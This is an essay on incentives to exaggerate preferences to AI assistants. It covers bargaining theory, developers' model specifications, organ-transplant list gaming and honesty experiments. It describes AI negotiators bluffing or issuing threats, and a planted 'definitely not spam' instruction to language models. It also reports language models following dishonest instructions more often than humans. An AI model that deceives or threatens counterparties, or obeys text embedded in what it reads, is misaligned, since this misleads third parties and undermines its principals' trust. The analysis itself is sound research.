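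Suppose Ben and Chloe disagree about how many evenings a month to have guests. Ben's ideal is 6. Chloe would like none, and each evening makes her 1 unit worse off. If they can't agree, a coin toss decides whose AI sets the number. If Ben's AI aims for 6 evenings, the coin toss gives Chloe 3 on average, so her AI won't accept more than 3 for certain unless she gets something in return. If his AI aims for 12, the average is 6. Six evenings for certain are then no worse for her than the coin toss, so Ben can get his ideal without giving anything up. If his AI aims for 16, the average is 8, and her AI would accept 6 and concede up to 2 units on another matter, such as who has the car at weekends.

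Ben takes a risk by programming his AI to want guests twelve times a month. If the talks fail and the AI wins the toss, it will fill the house that often. A defender of loyal AIs can reply that Ben should tell his AI the truth and let it do the bluffing. It is probably a better negotiator than he is, and if it wins the toss, it will have guests over only six times a month. This works as long as the AIs can't read one another's minds. If they can, a bluff fails and an AI that really wants twelve does better, as with the self-modifying AGIs of Miller and colleagues.

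The proposer accepted that exaggeration was a problem but argued that AIs would have to learn to negotiate with one another anyway.

Threats are another difficulty. Ben's AI might threaten to do something dreadful to Chloe if it won the toss, unless her AI gave way first. One suggested remedy is to set a floor under each AI's utility, so that it treats anything worse than the original lottery as equal to the lottery. Chloe's AI would then ignore the threat. But if a slightly bad outcome and a catastrophe were both below the floor, it would also treat them as equally bad and do nothing to prevent the catastrophe.

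### Haggling over a bicycle

ChatGPT Wallet already lets an assistant spend its owner's money on things like a sweater or a hotel room, according to OpenAI's release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026). The owner reviews the seller, the items and the total, then approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. An assistant has little reason to misstate what its owner wants when it pays a listed price, but it has plenty of reason to do so when it can haggle.

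The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple form of haggling in 1983. Suppose Ana wants to buy Ben's bicycle, which is worth *v* to her and *c* to him, where 1 stands for $100. Each knows their own value, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Ana's assistant submits a sealed bid, and Ben's submits a sealed asking price. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise Ben keeps the bicycle.

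If both assistants were honest, a trade would happen whenever the bicycle was worth more to Ana than to Ben. But if Ben's assistant is honest, Ana's does best to bid only two thirds of her value. If the bicycle is worth $80 to her, she gains $16 on average when her assistant bids honestly and $21.33 when it bids $53.33. Ben's assistant has a similar reason to ask for more than the bicycle is worth to him.

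In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, the figures are

bid = 2*v*/3 + 1/12

asking price = 2*c*/3 + 1/4.

We can check Ana's side by seeing what happens if her assistant raises its bid *b* by a tiny amount. That wins a few extra trades, each worth *v* − *b* to her. It also raises the price by half the increase in every trade she would have made anyway, and the number of those is proportional to *b* − 1/4, because Ben never asks for less than 1/4. At the best bid the two effects cancel out:

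*v* − *b* = (*b* − 1/4)/2.

Solving for *b* gives the formula above.

If the bicycle is worth $80 to Ana and $50 to Ben, her assistant bids $61.67, his asks for $58.33, and they trade at $60. If it is worth $60 to Ben, his assistant asks for $65 and there is no deal, although both would have been happy with $70. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that they trade only if

*v* − *c* ≥ 1/4.

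So the bicycle is sold only if it is worth at least $25 more to Ana than to Ben. About 44 per cent of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable ones. The average gain from trade would be $16.67 with full honesty, and in this equilibrium it is about $14.06, or about 84 per cent of what is available.

Ana's assistant understates how much she values the bicycle, the opposite of the lie in the kitchen dispute, because a buyer gains by seeming to want something less. Ben, the seller, overstates how much he wants to keep it. More importantly, Ana gains less if her assistant understates her value too far. If she values the bicycle at $80 and Ben plays his equilibrium strategy, she gains $15.13 on average by bidding $61.67, $11.34 by bidding $80, and only $3.84 by bidding $30. In the shared house, by contrast, reporting 50 worked just as well as 5.1.

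The linear strategies are only one equilibrium. In another, Ana always bids 0 and Ben always asks for 1, so they almost never trade, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. A fixed price of $50 that each can accept or reject removes every reason to lie, but it captures only 75 per cent of the possible gains.

### Why better negotiators can't close the gap

It may seem that cleverer assistants would find a way to make every worthwhile trade. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that they can't. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value, where the two values are independent, vary continuously over their ranges and could come out in either order. No arrangement can then meet all of these conditions in equilibrium:

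- They trade whenever the buyer values the item more.
- Neither of them expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal has to add money.

The bicycle shows why. Compare an Ana who values it at $80 with one who values it at $79. If every worthwhile trade happens, the $79 Ana gets the bicycle 79 per cent of the time. The $80 Ana could act exactly like her, and would then gain an extra dollar each time she got it. To stop her from pretending, the arrangement has to leave her at least 79 cents better off on average than the $79 Ana. If we add up these steps from zero, an Ana with value *v* must expect to gain at least

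*v*²/2,

which averages 1/6 over all her possible values. The same argument gives Ben an average of at least 1/6. But trade creates only 1/6 in total, so someone else would have to contribute another 1/6, or $16.67 per negotiation.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that when values are spread evenly, as they are here, no arrangement without a subsidy can achieve more than 84 per cent of the possible gains from trade. Chatterjee and Samuelson's haggling already reaches that limit.

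Assistants could get around the theorem by breaking one of its assumptions. If Ben's assistant could check what Ana had paid for similar bicycles, her value would no longer be private. If ten people were selling similar bicycles, Ben would lose his buyer by asking too much. Neither remedy helps much with Chloe's bedroom, because there is only one, and only she knows how much she minds the cold.

### What a central rule could copy

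The same theory also limits what loyalty can achieve compared with a central system. Imagine a trusted computer that asks Ana and Ben for their true values, works out the figures their assistants would have submitted, and applies the midpoint rule. In other words, it trades whenever *v* − *c* is at least 1/4, at a price of

(*v* + *c*)/3 + 1/6.

If the values are $80 and $50, the price is $60, as before. Ana has no reason to lie to the computer, because it already shades her bid in the way that suits her best. If she also understated her value, she would end up bidding too low.

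This is an example of the revelation principle. If people or their agents reach an outcome in an equilibrium of some game, a central rule could reach the same outcome with honest reports by playing their strategies for them. So if loyal assistants could always reach the best outcome by bargaining, a central rule could too. The impossibility theorems show that no central rule can always do this, so bargaining between loyal assistants can't either.

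However, the central rule that copies the bargaining isn't an impartial aggregator. If Ana reports $80 and Ben $60, their reports show that a trade would create $20 of value, but the rule has to block it. An assistant that maximised total welfare would make the trade. If people expected that, they would no longer have the same reason to be honest, so the central system has to be committed in advance to leaving some good trades undone.

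It also has to be trustworthy, because once Ana has revealed that she would pay $80, a dishonest operator could set the price at $79 and take a commission from Ben. When her own assistant bargains, Ben's side learns nothing beyond her bid. The designer of the central rule also needs to know how people's values are distributed, because the $25 gap is right only when they are spread evenly. Negotiators need similar knowledge to choose their bids, but a negotiator who guesses wrong mainly harms its owner and the other party, while a bad central rule affects everyone who uses it.

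Defenders of loyal assistants can add that when assistants bargain, what each side can offer or refuse limits what a claim can achieve. Suppose each housemate has a loyal assistant, two votes out of three decide how to spend the repair money, and the assistants can trade favours that are worth the same to everyone. Chloe needs one extra vote for the heating. Ana's assistant may claim that she won't switch for favours worth less than 4 units. But Ben's assistant can offer his vote for 3, and Ana would rather switch for 2.5 than lose the kitchen and get nothing in return. The two assistants keep undercutting each other until Chloe gets her heating for a small favour, so Ana gains nothing by claiming 4.

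The outcome depends heavily on the voting rule. If mending the heating needed everyone's consent, Ana and Ben could each hold out for 4 units. Chloe would refuse to pay 8 for something worth 6, and her bedroom would stay cold. Yet if she had given Ana and Ben 2 units each to mend the heating, all three would have been better off than if they had painted the kitchen. Bargaining also does nothing for someone who has nothing to offer. If Chloe has no money or favours to trade, her loyal assistant can explain how cold she is, but the other two have no reason to care.

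### A little weight for strangers

Russell's compromise would make them care a little. Let Ana's own assistant decide about the repair money, leave Ben out for the moment, and give other people's preferences a tenth of the weight of Ana's. Chloe's honest 6 then counts as 0.6 and loses to Ana's 1. A claim of 11 counts as 1.1 and wins. In general, if Ana has *t* units at stake and the assistant gives Chloe a weight of *w*, Chloe has to claim more than

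*t*/*w*.

At a weight of 0.01, she would need to claim more than 100. (With Ben's 1 unit included at a weight of 0.1, the total for the kitchen is 1.1, and Chloe needs slightly more than 11.)

The smaller weight means Chloe has to tell a bigger lie, which is harder to believe, but she still gains if the assistant believes it. The weight also changes who gets help, since an impartial aggregator would have given Chloe the heating if she had honestly reported 6, while this assistant gives it to her only if she reports nearly twice that.

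A small weight on other people's interests does more good when the owner has little at stake. If Ana had only 0.3 units at stake, Chloe's honest report of 6 would win. An assistant like this would let a person with a crying baby go ahead in a queue, a kind of consideration Russell found missing from loyal robots. It would also yield to someone who falsely claimed to be late for a flight. Each lie would harm Ana very little, but her assistant might meet dozens of strangers a day who all know that it yields to a convincing story.

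The designer could limit any one claim to 10 units. At a weight of 0.1, a single stranger could then add at most 1 unit, enough only to tie with Ana. But two strangers could outvote her, and ten thousand people with a trivial preference of 0.01 units each would add 10 units together without anyone exaggerating. To keep Ana's assistant mostly loyal in a city, the designer would have to give all strangers together a fixed share of the weight, which would leave each of them with almost no influence unless they organised.

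An assistant could also avoid harming strangers without trying to help them. Hanson objected in the comments on his review that a negative weight on harming others is the same as a large positive weight on helping them. A reader answered that a utility function can treat losses and gains differently if it measures both from the status quo. The reader is right about the mathematics, because an assistant could subtract 1 for every unit a stranger loses and add nothing for every unit a stranger gains.

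People would then argue about what counts as the status quo. If Chloe's heating stays broken, she is no worse off than yesterday but 6 units worse off than last winter, when it worked. She would have a reason to describe everything she wanted as something she had lost, and to exaggerate how much she missed it.

Russell's suggestion that society compensate Harriet could limit false claims, depending on who pays. If Chloe had to pay for the help she got from Ana's assistant, she wouldn't offer more than the heating was worth to her. If taxpayers compensated Ana instead, Chloe would have no reason not to exaggerate.

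### What developers tell their models about other people

The companies that build the leading assistants mostly side with the user, within limits. OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by source in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Fixed rules come first, followed in order by instructions from OpenAI, the application's developer and the user, and then by default guidelines. When instructions conflict, the higher-ranked one wins, however strongly anyone feels about the other. If they rank equally, the later one replaces the earlier one. Three housemates who typed into a single conversation as one user might therefore gain more by speaking last than by exaggerating.

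Outsiders' words usually reach the model inside quotations, files, web pages or the output of software tools. By default these have no authority, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks the model whether a blog comment advertising a cryptocurrency is spam. The model should answer that it is, even though the comment includes a message to language models saying that the comment is extremely relevant and definitely not spam.

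OpenAI gives third parties' preferences a limited role. The model should consider their plausible goals when interpreting an instruction and prefer ways of working that cause them little disruption. But it must not pursue aims of its own, such as enforcing morality. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest how to talk to the colleague but must never contact that person on its own initiative.

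OpenAI tells the model not to let dramatic claims about what is at stake change how it interprets higher-level rules. For example, a lower-level message may include a warning that thousands of people will die unless the model complies. This protects the rules from people who pose as utility monsters, but it also means the model ignores the rare warning that is true.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company doesn't ask its models to serve everyone directly. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it wants the models to follow the chain of command instead of pursuing that goal themselves. If the company trained them to obey only instructions that it thought good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. This argument is about who should hold power rather than about incentives, but it is also a reason not to have models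 weigh everyone's interests impartially.

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. An update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. The announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), lists five values that now organise the guidance: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also says that models should use judgement in unfamiliar situations while staying faithful to human direction and oversight. Harm minimisation and care could both give weight to outsiders, but the announcement doesn't mention adding up everyone's preferences.

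*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic wrote for its AI assistant, distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should give weight to from those whose interests it should give weight to. The first group, Claude's principals, consists of Anthropic, the businesses that build products with Claude, and users. Anyone else in a conversation is a non-principal, such as the other party when Claude translates for someone, or another AI agent negotiating for a different person. Claude doesn't have to follow non-principals' instructions, but it should still care about the wellbeing of those who are human.

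Claude's design combines loyalty to its user with some concern for other people, and nobody has put a number on how much weight their interests get. If Chloe emails Ana's assistant about her freezing bedroom, Claude isn't bound by an instruction in the email to spend the money on heating, but it should take her distress into account. She may therefore gain a little by overstating it. Anthropic recognises the general danger. It mostly prefers good judgement to strict rules, but it favours rules in some circumstances, including when their absence "would create exploitable incentives for manipulation".

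Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents intend.

Anthropic wants Claude, when it negotiates for someone, to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. This honesty could give Ana a reason to mislead her own assistant. Suppose Ben asks Claude for the most Ana would pay for the bicycle. If Claude answers truthfully, Ana does better if she has told it $62 rather than $80, because Claude will pass on the false limit, believing it to be true. If Claude declines to answer and bids $61.67, it has told no lie, and Ana can safely tell it that the bicycle is worth $80 to her.

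## How much people and their agents exaggerate in practice

Ana might do better by giving her own assistant a false limit, but she might not do it. Critics of impartial assistants expect people to exaggerate roughly as much as it benefits them, while defenders hope that most people are more honest. To find out, researchers need independent evidence of what people want. They can assign preferences in a laboratory, see whether people's claims change when a rule stops rewarding them, or compare what people say they would pay with what they do pay.

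### Budget votes with assigned preferences

People have a reason to exaggerate when a thermostat averages everyone's reports, but not when it uses the median. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) compared the two kinds of rule with 120 participants, mainly students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Groups of five divided 100 units of money among three public projects. Each person was assigned an ideal division at the start and earned more the closer the group's result came to it, up to 2 euros a round. Half the groups used the mean of the five proposals, and half used a version of the median.

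Under the mean rule, only 5.7 per cent of proposals matched the person's ideal, excluding one role in which honesty was the best strategy in equilibrium. When people didn't know one another's ideals, the share of honest proposals fell from 21 per cent in the first round to 2.3 per cent in the fifth. They learned to be less honest from the results alone, since nobody saw the others' individual proposals.

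Participants were better at some kinds of misreporting than others. In most roles, the equilibrium strategy was to put all the money on the project closest to one's ideal, and about 36 per cent of all proposals matched the equilibrium exactly. With one set of preferences, however, the equilibrium required two of the five people to put everything on a project that wasn't their favourite, and equilibrium play fell to about 11 per cent.

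The median rule needed an adjustment, because the median figures for three projects may not add up to the budget. If the medians are 10, 10 and 60 and the budget is 100, the rule scales them up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. This scaling can let people gain by lying. In one group, a person who wanted 20, 20 and 60 could get exactly that by proposing 35, 35 and 30, because the medians would then be 10, 10 and 30, which the rule would double. None of the participants who had an opportunity like this managed to use it.

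In Puppe and Rollmann's experiment, only 19 per cent of proposals under the median rule were honest, although honesty was an equilibrium strategy in 18 of the 20 roles. Most people couldn't move the median, so lying did them no harm. Some wrote afterwards that they had tried to irritate the others. When the whole group's ideals were public, those whose proposals mattered most were honest 42 per cent of the time, against 19 per cent for everyone else. Puppe and Rollmann found no support for some economists' suggestion that people tell the truth whenever they can't gain by lying.

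A rule that removes the reward for lying may therefore still receive many false reports. But the false reports did less damage under the median rule, which earned people about 18 per cent more per round than the mean rule. The experiment may also overstate how readily people lie, because its participants were proposing budgets. Proposing to put all the money on one project is a bargaining position, and it may feel less like lying than falsely telling a housemate that you can't bear the kitchen walls.

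### Livers and intensive care

On a transplant waiting list, each doctor makes claims on behalf of particular patients, as a loyal assistant would. The organ goes to whoever appears to need it most.

Before March 2002, liver patients in intensive care in the United States ranked ahead of all other patients on their local transplant list, so a hospital could raise a patient's priority by admitting them to intensive care even if they didn't need it. After the rules changed that month, priority depended on a score calculated from three blood tests, which are much harder to manipulate. *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010) compared the year before the change with the year after, covering about 10,600 transplants in total.

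The share of recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4 to 13.4 per cent. The average recipient was slightly sicker after the change, so better health can't explain the drop. It was also much larger in areas where several transplant centres competed for the same livers:

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients from intensive care, areas with one centre | 13.8% | 10.4% |
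| Recipients from intensive care, areas with several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| Average sickness score in intensive care, areas with one centre | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Average sickness score in intensive care, areas with several centres | 26.0 | 31.3 |

A centre with no local rival gains little by moving one of its patients up the list, because most of the people that patient overtakes are also its own. The sickness scores suggest that centres with rivals had been admitting healthier people to intensive care. Competition was strong in Chicago, where a newspaper reported that some of the University of Illinois' intensive-care patients had spent weekends at home, and that one was having dinner in a restaurant when he learned that a liver was available. The university later paid a $2 million fine.

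But Snyder found no evidence that the livers had gone to the wrong people. Competing centres seem to have moved their own sickest patients to the top, so their exaggerations roughly cancelled out, much as Ana's and Chloe's did when they both misreported their ideal temperatures. Hospitals still filled intensive-care beds unnecessarily, and a centre that didn't exaggerate would have disadvantaged its own patients.

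### Hearts before and after 2018

Scanlon, Hollenbeak and colleagues (2004) found the same link with competition in an earlier study of heart transplants, *Does competition for transplantable hearts encourage 'gaming' of the waiting list?* Areas with more competition listed more patients in the most urgent category, but the link was no longer statistically significant after a 1999 rule clarified who belonged in that category. This evidence is weaker than the liver study's because, as Snyder points out, Scanlon and colleagues had only aggregate data and couldn't tell whether gaming changed who received a heart.

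Suspicion continued after the 1999 rule. Heart patients still gained priority by receiving more intensive treatment, and research by William Parker and colleagues, described in Cardiovascular Business' *JACC study*, suggests that some centres overtreated patients to improve their chances of a transplant. In October 2018, a new policy replaced the three levels of urgency with six. Patients with a balloon pump, a temporary device in the aorta that helps a failing heart, now belonged in the second most urgent level, while those with a longer-lasting type of mechanical pump dropped to the fourth.

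If doctors had kept treating patients as before, about 6 per cent of new candidates would have been expected to enter the top two priority levels, but more than 25 per cent did. *Between-center variation in high-priority listing status under the new heart allocation policy* (2021), which covers 96 American centres, also reports far more high-priority listings with mechanical support than expected. In *Survival trends in heart transplant patients supported on ECMO and IABP* (2024), Echieh, Hamidi and colleagues found that the share of patients with a balloon pump when they joined the list rose from 4.6 to 17.4 per cent. The share with a pump at the time of transplant roughly quadrupled.

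These numbers show that treatment followed the rule, but not why. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* offers an innocent explanation, that the new policy sent hearts to sicker patients, as intended. New technology may also have kept alive people who would once have died or become too ill for a transplant. In the paper's high-urgency group, fewer patients died or deteriorated while waiting, and three-year survival after transplant was about the same as before.

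The innocent explanation works less well for patients with certain inherited or unusual heart conditions. According to *Impact of the new heart allocation policy*, most of them joined the list at the fourth level and received a heart at the second, apparently because of balloon pumps. The new levels depend heavily on treatments that don't generally help people with these conditions. Echieh and colleagues also considered whether a newer way of inserting the pumps explained the overall increase, but doctors had described that method before the policy changed.

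Fickinger and colleagues hoped that people would stop acting out false preferences if they had to live with the consequences. On the transplant list, a patient given a balloon pump risks bleeding and poor blood flow to other organs, but may also gain a heart, which is worth a great deal of risk. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "device game" and argues that it is rampant. The liver data support such a strong claim better than the heart data do, because blood tests gave Snyder a separate measure of how sick the patients were.

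### Asking for an exception

Transplant centres can also argue in writing that a heart patient deserves a higher priority than the standard criteria allow. The patient gets the requested priority immediately, and a regional board reviews the case later. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) examined 38,594 adults who joined the list between October 2018 and the end of 2023. Centres made such requests for 8,269 of them, and the boards approved 96.9 per cent of the requests.

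About a quarter of these 8,269 patients received a heart before the board received the paperwork. The boards later denied the requests of 115 of them. If those 115 had kept their expected priority, the hearts could have gone first to 7,381 other candidates, of whom 117 died or became too ill for a transplant within six weeks. These figures don't show that the exceptions caused 117 losses, because each heart could have gone to only one person, so most of the other candidates would not have received one of these hearts anyway.

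The decision to approve or deny a request doesn't prove whether the doctors exaggerated. But Ahn and colleagues cite earlier research showing that patients with exceptions are considerably less likely to die while waiting than patients who meet the standard criteria. The share of patients for whom centres requested exceptions also ranged from none to all. These differences would be surprising if the requests simply reflected how ill the patients were.

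For livers, a national board has reviewed requests in advance since 2019. Approval rates fell without any effect on deaths among people waiting. A shared assistant could likewise check a claim of urgency before acting on it, at least when a short delay does no harm.

Anagnostides and colleagues propose random audits, with a penalty when a hospital can't justify using a device. Suppose a false claim gains a hospital 1 unit, auditors check one claim in ten, and a hospital they catch loses the gain and incurs a penalty. A false claim succeeds nine times in ten, so the penalty must exceed 9 units to make lying unprofitable. Monitoring can change behaviour quickly. In 2024, the organisations that distribute organs bypassed the official order in 20 per cent of cases, but after federal scrutiny began in 2025 this fell to 9 per cent by early 2026. But auditors can check a hospital's use of a balloon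 pump against the patient's medical records, and they have no similar records to consult when Ana says how much she dislikes her kitchen.

### What people say they would pay

Economists often ask people how much they would pay for something that has no market price, such as a cleaner river. Some experiments compare these answers with what people pay when the offer is real. List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, analysed 29 such experiments to see which features of a study affected the gap between the two amounts.

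Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, questioned List and Gallet's finding that the gap between hypothetical and real amounts is smaller when people state what they would pay for something than when they state what they would accept to give it up. That finding depended on two extreme figures from a single study, which had used different methods for the hypothetical and the real amounts. List and Gallet's finding that people overstate less for private goods than for public ones still held.

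To avoid such problems, Murphy and colleagues included only studies that measured willingness to pay in money and used the same method for the stated and actual amounts. That left 83 comparisons from 28 studies. On average, the stated amount was 2.6 times the actual one, but a few very large ratios raised this average, and the median was 1.35. A later, larger analysis, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, covers 462 observations from 87 studies and finds that people overstate by a factor of two.

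If Ana, Ben and Chloe all overstated their preferences by the same factor, the heating would still win. The outcome could change if they exaggerated by different factors. The ratios that Murphy and colleagues collected ranged from 0.76 to 25, but each compares averages for a whole group of respondents, so they don't show how much exaggeration varies from person to person.

Larger stated amounts in these studies tended to be more inflated. The statistical model predicted almost no overstatement for a stated value of $10, but overstatement by a factor of 2 for one of $32.50. If the same pattern held within a household, Chloe would exaggerate by the largest factor because she has the most at stake, and the heating would win more easily. People overstated less when they chose between options than when they named a figure, so a designer could ask Ana whether she would rather have the kitchen or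 a particular sum of money. Murphy and colleagues warn, however, that their results change with the choice of statistical model and that nobody has a full theory of why the gap exists.

The gap also doesn't directly measure strategic exaggeration. Someone who promises $20 for a cleaner river and later pays $10 may have wanted to influence the survey, or may have forgotten about other expenses, such as rent. An assistant that asks for numbers would get some inflated ones even from people who aren't trying to manipulate it.

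### Why people hold back

In other experiments, lying is safe and profitable, yet many people don't do it. Typically, a participant rolls a die in private and earns more money for reporting a higher number. In *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and offering more money made little difference. Their new experiments suggested that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

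How much this would help an impartial assistant depends on how the lying is spread. Suppose reports can go up to 10 and each housemate moves a quarter of the way from the truth to the limit. Ana and Ben then report 3.25 each, a total of 6.5, while Chloe reports 7. The heating still wins. But suppose instead that each of them has a one in four chance of being a liar who reports 10, and is otherwise honest. The kitchen wins whenever Ana or Ben lies, which happens with probability

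1 − (¾ × ¾) = 7/16,

or about 44 per cent. The average amount of exaggeration is the same in both cases, but in the second the house often makes the wrong choice.

In a large group, these differences average out. Imagine 200 residents like Ana and 100 like Chloe. If a quarter of each group reports 10 and everyone else is honest, the heating wins by 700 to 650. If 30 per cent do so, the kitchen wins by 740 to 720. In general, if a fraction *f* of each group lies, the kitchen wins when

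2 × (1 + 9*f*) > 6 + 4*f*,

which means when *f* is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. The figures from dice experiments can't tell us which side of that line a real system would fall on, but they show that a modest change in honesty could matter a great deal.

People may well be less honest with a shared assistant than in the dice experiments, where the money comes from a researcher and no rival is lying at the same time. In Karlsruhe, people competed over a result and became less honest as they learned how the rule worked. Engelmann and Grimm's players also competed, and without a budget they rarely admitted that a preference was weak, although each had a definite true answer to report. Ana has nothing as definite as a die roll to check her claim against, so she can decide that the kitchen really is unbearable without ever feeling that she has lied.

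People could be even less honest with a large system because they don't see who loses out. Ana knows that Chloe will be cold, but a resident who exaggerates to a city's assistant may never meet the people who go without. She may also assume that everyone else exaggerates and see her own exaggeration as self-defence. But each person has less effect on a large group's decision, so she has less to gain from working out a good lie. Some people may also stay honest whether or not anyone is watching, because they value honesty for its own sake.

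### When the audience is a machine

People who want to look honest should feel less pressure to tell the truth when no person receives their report. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Alain Cohn, Tobias Gesche and Michel André Maréchal (2022) tested this in two experiments with 866 people, who could earn money by misreporting coin tosses. People cheated about three times as much when they reported to a machine as when they reported to a person. Giving the machine human features made no difference. Those who reported to a person were especially reluctant to claim unlikely results, which suggests they worried about looking suspicious. Dishonest people preferred to report to the machine when they had a choice.

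A friendly voice may therefore do little to keep a household assistant's users honest. Letting the housemates see one another's claims might do more, because Ana would have to tell Chloe that paint matters more to her than heat. But Ana would also learn from the others' claims how much she needed to exaggerate, and the coin-toss experiments didn't test an assistant that shares claims.

Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse ran 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants for *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025). People who thought an AI would assess them emphasised their analytical side and played down their intuition and emotions, because they believed that an AI gives more weight to analysis.

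This change in how people present themselves isn't always a lie, and it can make preferences look weaker as well as stronger. If Chloe thinks an assistant favours calm, analytical reasons, she may understate how miserable the cold makes her. But if an assistant openly adds up everyone's preferences, people know exactly what it values, so they would have good reason to emphasise their feelings instead.

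### When someone else makes the claim

Delegating a claim can make dishonesty easier. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) had people report die rolls for money, either personally or through a machine. About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others only set the machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them profit from false reports without specifying what to report. No more than 16 per cent of this group chose full honesty.

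Köbis and colleagues also found that language models carried out fully dishonest instructions much more often than human agents did. An explicit instruction not to misreport, given with the task, helped more than general warnings against dishonesty.

In the shared house, Ana might therefore never say that she wants the kitchen by 5.1 units. She could ask her own assistant to "make the best case" and let it choose the words. If Chloe did the same, the impartial assistant would have to compare two pieces of advocacy, even though neither Ana nor Chloe had clearly decided to lie. A designer could reduce this by making each person confirm the exact claim before their assistant sends it. However, die rolls have a right answer, so the results don't show how an agent would describe a preference that its owner has never put into numbers.

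Human agents can also exaggerate for people they want to help, as transplant centres show. A doctor who writes an exception request has to spend time on it and risks their professional reputation. Software removes most of that effort. When a council received a long, well-argued objection to a building project, the length used to be weak evidence that somebody cared enough to write it. A resident with a language model can now produce the same letter in a minute. Officials would do better to judge the letter by its facts, such as how close the writer lives to the site, than by its length or tone.

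### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies asked people to report the strength of their preferences to an AI that openly weighed everyone's. The groups in Karlsruhe used a formula to combine their proposals, the people who cheated on coin tosses weren't competing with anyone, and the machines that reported die rolls each served one person.

A direct test could use groups of three strangers. In each round, a computer would tell each person how much money they would earn from option X and from option Y. In some rounds, two people would gain £1 each from X and the third £6 from Y, as in the house. In others, the two would gain £4 each, so the majority's option would also produce the larger total gain. Everyone would then tell the assistant how much they wanted their option, in their own words and with a number from 0 to 10, knowing that it would add up the preferences and choose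 the option with the larger total. Because the researchers would have set the payments, they could see how much each person exaggerated.

The study would randomly assign groups to report to a language model, report to a human mediator who followed the same rule, or type their numbers into a plain form. Comparing the groups would show whether reporting to a language model changes how much people exaggerate. In another version, each person's own assistant would write the claim. The groups should play at least twenty rounds with changing partners, since people who are honest at first may start exaggerating later. The study would need dozens of independent groups to give a clear answer.

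Real wants are vaguer than assigned payments, so a second stage could use people who already share an office or a house. Each person would privately choose several times between a real improvement and different sums of money, and the researchers would carry out one of those choices at random. Someone who exaggerated could end up with the improvement when they would have preferred the money. The researchers would have to promise never to show these choices to the assistant, and keep that promise. Weeks later, the same people would tell the assistant how much they wanted the improvement.

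Money means more to some people than to others, so the researchers should compare each person's later claim with that person's own earlier choices. As a control, some participants would describe the same preferences to an assistant that served only them. They would have nothing to gain by exaggerating, so any inflation in their claims would come from habit or poor self-knowledge. Any additional inflation among the other participants would measure how much they responded to the incentive. The researchers should report how much inflation varied from person to person as well as the average, because one determined exaggerator can change a small group's decision even when everyone else is honest.
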